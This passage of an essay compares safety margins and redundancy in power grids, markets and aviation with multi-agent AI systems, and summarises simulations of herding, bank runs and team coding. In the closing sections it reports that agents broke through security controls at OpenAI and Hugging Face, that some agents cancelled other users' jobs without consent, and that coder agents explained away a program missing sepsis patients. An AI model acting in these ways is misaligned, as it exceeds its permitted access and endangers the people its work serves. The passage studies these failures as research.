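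Sagan listed three ways in which adding guards to a nuclear site could reduce its security. The guards may share a weakness, each may leave the work to the others, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, adds that guards in a larger force may feel less valued, but objects that these arguments don't rule out a substantial benefit from more guards. They show only that the number needs careful thought.

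A calculation supports Bunn's caution. If two devices each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation c, both fail with probability p² + cp(1 − p). At p = 0.001 and c = 0, the probability is one in a million. At c = 0.1 it is about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse than a designer who assumed independence would expect, but still ten times better than having one device. The backup does net harm only if it causes more accidents than it prevents. Sagan's cases show that safeguards can cause dangerous incidents, but not how often this happens compared with how often safeguards prevent accidents.

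### What the high-reliability researchers found

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin note that earlier studies predicted most organisations doing dangerous, tightly coupled work would fail spectacularly at some point. The organisations they observed were doing much better, which they credited to constant training, close attention to small problems, and backups among people as well as equipment. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people check the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and even the most junior sailor can call off a landing.

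The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. Those totals do not show what caused the improvement, because the fleet also got smaller and its aircraft and flight decks changed.

*The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011) recounts how the two sides responded to each other. Sagan had presented their theories as rivals. La Porte denied this and described the Berkeley work as a continuation of Perrow's, but Perrow rejected the connection and suspected that the researchers had grown too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. The Berkeley group spent long periods watching ordinary work, whereas Perrow and Sagan relied mainly on documents written after something had gone wrong. Each method has a bias, since observers on a safe ship see few accidents and accident files contain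 little about normal operations.

Nobody has found an easy way to settle the argument. The United States has never had an accidental nuclear detonation, which favours the optimists, but Sagan can reply that luck played a part. He concluded that the military had performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected", as quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Perrow's position is even harder to test. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, 2009), a reply to Perrow, reports that he considered normal accidents inevitable whatever practices an organisation follows, a claim that no number of safe years can disprove. Perrow also concedes that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Challenger* space shuttle were not true system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes.

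### Leveson's objections to both sides

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that both groups misjudged the systems they studied. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems and manufacturing among the least, but airliners rarely crash, while refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. He rated whole industries, although engineers can build the same kind of system with loose or tight coupling. He admitted that he might have judged coupling partly by how often accidents happened, which would make his theory circular.

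Leveson and colleagues argue that the high-reliability researchers made a similar mistake. Designers made air traffic control less tightly coupled by dividing the airspace into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart, so its safety doesn't show that careful people can keep a tightly coupled system safe. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft, and landing them safely is the purpose of the exercise. Most companies have tighter schedules, newer technology and goals that compete with safety. Studying only organisations with good safety records also cannot show that their habits produced those records, because unsafe organisations might have the same habits.

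Leveson and colleagues say the two sides of the redundancy debate were discussing different dangers. Backups protect against random breakdowns but not against an error in every copy, as NATS found with its two computers. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint of *Challenger*'s booster rockets. Cold weather affected both, and having a spare had encouraged managers to launch. Leveson and colleagues prefer to remove the hazard or make parts less dependent on one another, and they consider redundancy one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe.

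A junior sailor can safely stop a landing on an aircraft carrier because there is usually little other traffic for the aircraft to meet as it flies past. At busy airports, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. As with the settings on the water tank, whether the action is safe depends on what else is nearby.

Leveson's criticism is the most useful of the three positions for sizing margins, because it replaces a general argument about whether accidents are inevitable with specific questions about a design. But it does not solve Perrow's problem. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that loose coupling is often less efficient, and Rasmussen's account gives reasons to expect that somebody will eventually tighten the coupling again to save money.

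### Distance, time and capital

All three fields hold margins in distance, time and capital, though they rely on them to different degrees.

| Field | Distance | Time | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Gap between a line's load or voltage and its relay's limit | 15 minutes to recover from a large loss of supply | Spare generators and lines |
| Financial trading | Price bands, often 5 or 10 per cent | Pauses, from five seconds to 15 minutes | Collateral and traders' own money |
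| Aviation | 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet | About 35 seconds from a TCAS advisory to the closest approach | Unused room in the airspace |

A safety margin is useful mainly because it provides time to respond. The aircraft at Überlingen were closing at 718 knots, so a separation of 5 nautical miles would have given them 25 seconds, less than the 35 seconds at which TCAS acts. An air traffic controller therefore has to intervene long before two such aircraft are that close. An overloaded power line may last 20 minutes, unless its relay trips first. Prices may stay within a 5 per cent band all day in a calm market but for only moments in a crash. The margin is large enough only if whoever has to respond can do so in the time available.

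Finance has its own version of the N-1 rule. A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and pays if one of them cannot. International standards adopted in 2012 require it to hold enough financial resources to survive the default of the member that would cost it most in extreme conditions. The largest cross-border clearing houses, and those handling riskier contracts, must be able to survive the default of two members. The weakness is again correlation, because a crash that ruins one trading firm may ruin others with similar positions.

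The capital that traders must hold can set off a cascade, unlike a power line's spare capacity. Suppose a fund has $12 million and holds futures worth $100 million, for which the clearing house demands 8 per cent in collateral. Prices fall by 3 per cent, leaving the fund with $9 million and a position of $97 million. That is still enough to meet the 8 per cent requirement, which is now $7.8 million. But falling prices make the market look riskier, so the clearing house raises the requirement to 12 per cent. The fund's $9 million now supports a position of only $75 million, and it has to sell $22 million of futures. If many funds do the same, prices fall further and the clearing house has reason to ask for more collateral.

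The clearing house is protecting itself sensibly, but doing so uses up the other traders' safety margins. European rules let it collect at least 25 per cent extra in calm periods and draw on this buffer when its calculated requirements rise sharply. This makes the later increase smaller but ties up traders' money in calm periods.

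## Do the lessons carry over to AI agents

The funds in the last example sold together because they faced the same collateral rule. AI agents might also act together, because many of them run on the same few language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can also plan and use other software. Several research groups have compared these agents with the controllers in grids, markets and aircraft. Experiments, mostly in simulated settings, support some parts of the comparison better than others.

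### The comparison, point by point

Hammond and colleagues argue that errors that would be acceptable in isolation could compound in a network of agents, and they cite research on the 2010 flash crash in support. Their list of risks includes correlated failures among similar agents, which correspond to common-mode response, and feedback loops among agents that adapt to one another, which correspond to reinforcing feedback.

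*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, states more directly that good behaviour by the components does not always produce good behaviour by the whole. It supports this with imagined scenarios, including one in which AI agents trading electricity on a smart grid make prices volatile by following one another. Another example, in which a mistake in an AI-run grid causes a blackout, fits less well because a controller that makes a mistake may not be individually correct.

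| | Older controllers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Common setting | Dip counters copied from campus to campus | Many agents running on one model |
| Shared medium | A power line, a price, a stretch of airspace | A market, a budget, a calendar, a body of code |
| Speed | Milliseconds to seconds | Often minutes per decision |
| Behaviour | Follows a setting or a written rule | Varies with the wording of a request and from run to run |
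| Communication | Little, apart from signals such as those between TCAS units | Messages in ordinary language |
| Meaning of "correct" | Matches the setting | No agreed meaning |

The similarity in speed is limited. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, timed one published trading system at over four minutes per decision, far slower than a relay or a high-frequency trading program. A person could step in during that time, but not if hundreds of agents needed checking at once.

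Failures may also spread between AI agents by routes that engineers are not used to tracing. An overloaded power line shifts its load onto other lines, so a map of the grid gives some idea of where a failure could spread. In *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out that shared models and synchronised automation can create links that physical maps omit. For example, a water company and a bank that are not physically connected might still use the same model.

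### Many agents on one model

The correlation formula for devices that trip together also gives the effective number of independent decision-makers in a group of agents. If N agents make decisions with a correlation of c between any two of them, their average decision varies as much as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)c) independent agents would. As N grows, this number approaches 1/c.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) applies this to AI agents that manage people's savings. One company accounted for about 80 per cent of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, and different companies' models also tend to agree. Kohli's estimates imply a correlation of about 0.49 between two agents' views of the market, so millions of agents would provide only about two independent views. Dividing the clients evenly among very many companies would raise the number of independent views only to 3.5.

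Experiments with real language models show that a shared input can make agents crowd together. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 agents a choice of two roads and a routing tip. When the tip came with a one-sentence warning that others might follow it, agents on a GPT model crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched. Models from two other families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road.

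Giving each agent a different input can help a group spread out its requests. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups using a model called Sol averaged 6.00 jobs with no number in their instructions, 5.12 when all nine agents received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different number. Gemini groups also averaged 7.25 with different numbers, up from 5.04 with none. The numbers had no effect on a third model, Haiku, which made the same choice every time.

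### AI-managed savings in past crashes

Kohli also simulated what such agents would do to share prices. Each client's agent reads the news, forms a view, checks the client's risk and trades. Half the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30 per cent halve their exposure once the client has lost 15 per cent. Both rules protect the client, but they make many agents sell at about the same time.

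Sales can also cause further sales by lowering the price. As in the branching model of cascades, an initial fall grows by a factor of 1/(1 − κ), where κ is the further fall that each one-point fall causes. But in Kohli's main simulation, large sales move the price less per share than small ones, so the further sales die out. Even in a harsher version without this feature, in which every agent followed the selling rules, the estimated κ reached only 0.06, which would enlarge a fall by about 6 per cent. Most of the danger in the simulation therefore seems to come from agents selling at the same time rather than from sales causing further sales.

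On the worst days, the agents caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an older kind of automated adviser with identical views. The older adviser checked each client about once a month, on staggered dates. The comparison is imprecise, since at one level of adoption the estimated ratio was 1.82 with a margin of error of 0.79.

Kohli then replayed the real share returns from seven periods of market stress and added agents that managed 10 per cent of the market. The table shows four of those periods.

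| Episode | Fall without agents | Change with agents (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 hedge fund crisis | 25.3% | 2.5 deeper |
| 2008 financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 shallower |
| 2011 euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 deeper |
| 2020 pandemic crash | 39.7% | 8.6 deeper |

The agents did the most harm in the fast crash of 2020. In the long decline of 2008, they sold early and began buying again before prices reached the bottom, so the final fall was slightly smaller.

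| Remedy | Change in the fall that agents cause on the worst days |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model suppliers | None |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' trading once their combined orders are large | −35% |
| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The first remedy's failure is surprising given the estimate of two independent investors. Kohli explains that the models' outputs mostly lead agents to swap one share for another, whereas the risk rules make them sell shares in general. Having more suppliers did limit the damage when one model was wrong about the news. The market fell by 1.05 per cent when the error came from the dominant supplier's model, but by only 0.19 per cent when it came from the model of one of ten equal suppliers.

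These results support the lesson from Virginia's data centres that varying the settings of automatic devices can matter more than varying their manufacturers. But Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, so the simulation is closer to a test of portfolio insurance on a larger scale than to a test of how AI agents behave.

### Four hundred agents in a falling market

Wang and Saxena let language models decide whether to sell. They showed three models 108 snapshots of a market, three times each. Each snapshot gave recent prices, the number of shares held and the profit or loss so far. Without any news, the GPT model Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 per cent of cases after a 6 per cent fall if its shares were already losing money. Gemini sometimes sold in that position too, but often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares.

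The researchers turned these answers into probabilities and gave them to 400 simulated agents, each of which had 300 shares and made one decision every four minutes. The simulated market also contained traders who bought whenever the price dropped below a fixed value. A large outside seller then caused a crash about the size of the one in 2010.

| Agents in the market | Deepest fall after moderate selling | Deepest fall in the large crash |
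|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 using Luna's answers | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 using Gemini's answers | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 400 using DeepSeek's answers | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 divided among the three | 4.9% | 12.8% |

Mixing models helped here, although it made no difference to market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation. The results are compatible because Kohli's agents followed the same kinds of selling rules whichever model they used, while Wang and Saxena's three models made different decisions about whether to sell at all. Mixing models can therefore reduce a crash only if the models control the decision that causes it.

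The crash deepened to 35.9 per cent when the DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four, because they sold before other traders had absorbed the earlier sales. When each agent had its own interval, between one and ten minutes, the fall was 13.3 per cent.

Two controls outside the language model removed the agents' effect on the large crash. One froze new orders for ten minutes after a sudden price drop, and the other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3 per cent. But when the agents' shares were sold automatically at a 3 per cent loss, the price fell by more than half in all 150 runs of the crash. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limit, and the automatic orders bypassed the freeze. Even in an ordinary hour, the freeze halted 400 Gemini agents about 2.4 times.

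The 17.3 per cent figure depends on only nine answers for each combination of conditions. When the researchers resampled those answers, the fall ranged from 15.8 to 18.1 per cent. Other assumptions matter more, such as the number of bargain-hunting traders. With twice as many, the crash was smaller, and the same agents deepened it from 4.6 to 8.6 per cent. The models also received very little information and could not find out who else was selling or why.

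### Agents that can make agreements

Unlike relays, AI agents can negotiate. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested whether negotiation prevents a bank run. Fifteen agents had money in a bank that could survive if enough of them left it there. Each withdrawal could force the bank to sell assets at a discount, so an agent that expected others to withdraw had a reason to withdraw first.

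The researchers ran the game five times with each of seven models. The bank failed in 77 per cent of runs when the agents could not communicate, and in 26 per cent when depositors could form a coalition and commit to staying. In a similar game about lenders who could demand early repayment, agreements organised by the borrower worked better than coalitions.

An agreement of this kind needs more than conversation. In the game, software enforced every commitment and prevented agents from lying about who had joined. Timing also mattered, as successful groups made broad commitments before many agents had started to protect themselves. Similarly, disconnecting customers in Ohio in 2003 would have helped only before the cascade took hold.

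In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of agents, each serving a different person, with a single agent that served everyone. For the comparison, they created 77 scenarios in which people shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. The single agent generally achieved the better result for the group.

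With Claude Opus 5 and the shared computing budget, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. A team achieved 30 per cent when its members could send messages and 7 per cent when they could not. Larger teams often did less. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents in teams of four did something, but only 10 per cent did in teams of sixteen.

In the group orders, messages often arrived too late to matter. One person had a specific request, such as paying a larger share of the bill. In at least 94 per cent of cases, somebody sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the text the agent was working from included it in only 47 to 67 per cent. The Boeing crew's radio report over Überlingen similarly went unheard.

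But more communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could send private messages found suitable appointments in 69.5 per cent of cases, compared with 81.0 per cent for those that could not. Both teams could read the calendar and shared patient notes. Clearer instructions, including a rule to book urgent patients for the same day, raised the messaging team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3.

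### Safety that belongs to nobody

Agents can also neglect a problem when they all work for the same employer. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders.

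The agents had to choose between the program's two goals, which were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27, at an average cost of at least $1,445. A program that stayed within $1,000 could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the cases.

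Teams usually chose a less safe balance than single agents, but the size of the difference was hard to predict. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

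The team members tended to keep to their own part of the work. They were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. These three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap on the sepsis task. The evidence was weaker for the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Another Claude model classified the behaviour from the agents' records and may have made some errors.

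Each coder could do its own part correctly and still leave the safety of the whole program to somebody else. Sagan raised a similar concern about guards at a nuclear site, each of whom may leave the work to the others. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down what the whole program had to achieve.

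### What an STPA analysis could and could not do

STPA, the method of looking for commands that are unsafe in some circumstances, suits the group order well. The loss to prevent is an order that leaves out somebody's request. Any agent can place the order, and its feedback includes messages from the other agents. Placing the order is unsafe when an unread message contains a request, because the agent's information about what people want is out of date. The analyst could therefore require the ordering software to block the order until the agent has read its messages.

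Paliskara and colleagues tested that rule, though they did not derive it through STPA. They reran cases in which Claude teams had failed. With the rule, 73.1 per cent of the Opus 5 teams honoured the request, compared with 45.5 per cent in a rerun without changes. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 62.3 and 30.3 per cent. Letting only one agent place the order made almost no difference, presumably because that agent could still act before reading its messages.

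STPA is harder to use when an agent has the information and still does the wrong thing. Some of the coders on the sepsis task found that the program missed patients and then ignored the problem or explained it away. An analyst can write down a dip counter's whole process model in one sentence, but nobody can do that for a language model. The analyst can still use STPA to list the commands that would be dangerous, but not all the reasons an agent might issue them.

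The control structure may also change after the analyst has finished, because an agent that can message any other agent or acquire a new tool can add connections.

Somebody must also have the authority to act on the analysis. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes three situations: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations accept common rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. A safety lead is practical in the first situation. The recloser and the dip counters in Virginia resemble the second.

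The three questions are harder to answer for an AI agent than for a relay. Its "designer" might be the company that trained the model, the business that deployed it or the person who gave it a task, and they may want different things. The sepsis task had two stated goals that no program could meet together, so Srinivasan and colleagues used a single agent's choice as the standard. This is reasonable for measuring the effect of teamwork, but a hospital might prefer a different balance between the goals.

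### Warnings and real incidents

The Bank of England takes the possibility of common-mode selling seriously. In a letter that British MPs published in April 2026, it said that it was testing AI risks through simulations, with a focus on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). On 30 June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, warned in *Agents of change* (2026) that agents which respond alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress".

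Breeden's speech was milder than Wang and Saxena suggest. They describe the Bank's message as a warning that AI agents could trigger a market meltdown, but she used the word "meltdown" only when asking whether markets might need circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. She also said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work, such as research, although this could change quickly.

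Some engineers want AI agents to be the first to respond when an online service breaks. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, compares such agents with automation in aviation and treats them as a new kind of control automation in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). A controller needs to be complex to handle many kinds of trouble, but that complexity makes its behaviour harder for people to predict. Hochstein expects that an agent will one day make a fault worse by trying to fix it, and that engineers will then have to struggle against it.

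He compares this with the crashes of Air France flight 447 in 2009 and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. In the MAX crashes, an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, which is close to the struggle he describes. But all three accidents began with false instrument readings, so they are better examples of automation that people could not follow than of correct controllers in conflict.

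Hochstein's main evidence about AI agents is a real incident in which OpenAI's agents broke through security controls at OpenAI and at the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing a task. Paliskara and colleagues cite the same incident as serious harm from a multi-agent system. The incident shows that agents can behave in ways their owners did not expect, but it is weaker evidence for an interaction failure, because agents that break security rules fail the second of the three questions.

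The experiments involve real AI behaviour to very different degrees.

| Study | What made the decisions | What was artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Fixed rules | The agents, their clients and the market's response |
| Wang and Saxena | Probabilities taken from language models' answers | The market and the agents' trading |
| Fu and colleagues | Language models | The bank, the borrower and the money |
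| Srinivasan and colleagues | Language models writing working programs | The patient records and the decision to use the program |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Language models using software tools | The users, budgets, appointments and orders |

None of these studies measured harm to real patients, customers or investors. Kohli notes that large-scale data on trading by AI agents do not yet exist.

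### The case against the comparison

One objection is that people choose the accidents after the fact. Anyone who searches the history of grids, markets and aviation for harmful interactions will find some, but will miss the far more numerous days when controllers worked well together. The same objection applies to the experiments. Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which a bank run was possible but avoidable, and Srinivasan and colleagues picked tasks on which teams were already known to do worse. A failure rate of 77 per cent in such a game is weak evidence of how often real agents would cause a bank run.

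The comparison is more convincing where it yields predictions that researchers can test. The history of the dip counters suggests that varied settings should reduce simultaneous selling, and they did in Kohli's simulation. The missed radio call at Überlingen suggests that better communication should help, but agents with more ways to communicate often did no better at the clinic.

Another objection is that few of the historical accidents were pure interaction failures. Trees and broken software started the 2003 blackout, the air traffic controller at Überlingen acted too late, and flight 1951 had a faulty altimeter. This could mean that AI companies should first concentrate on making each agent reliable, which would certainly help. In the group orders, the Claude teams made at least one unfounded claim about a person in more than half of their runs. But interactions still matter. In 2003,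 relays that worked as set spread the failure, and in the bank run, no agent had to malfunction for the bank to fail.

The most serious objection is that an AI agent can consider things that a relay cannot. An agent in place of the Sammis–Star relay could have read the weather report, checked the neighbouring lines and called an operator. The single agents on the sepsis task did something similar when they tested the whole program and fixed the problems they found.

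Considering the wider situation does not guarantee a better result, though. The 50 agents choosing a road were warned about what others might do, and they responded in the same way. An agent that sees a wider problem also needs permission to act on it. In the runs with a shared computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. This interference usually came with a better result for the group, but few people would want other assistants to be able to cancel their own assistant's work.
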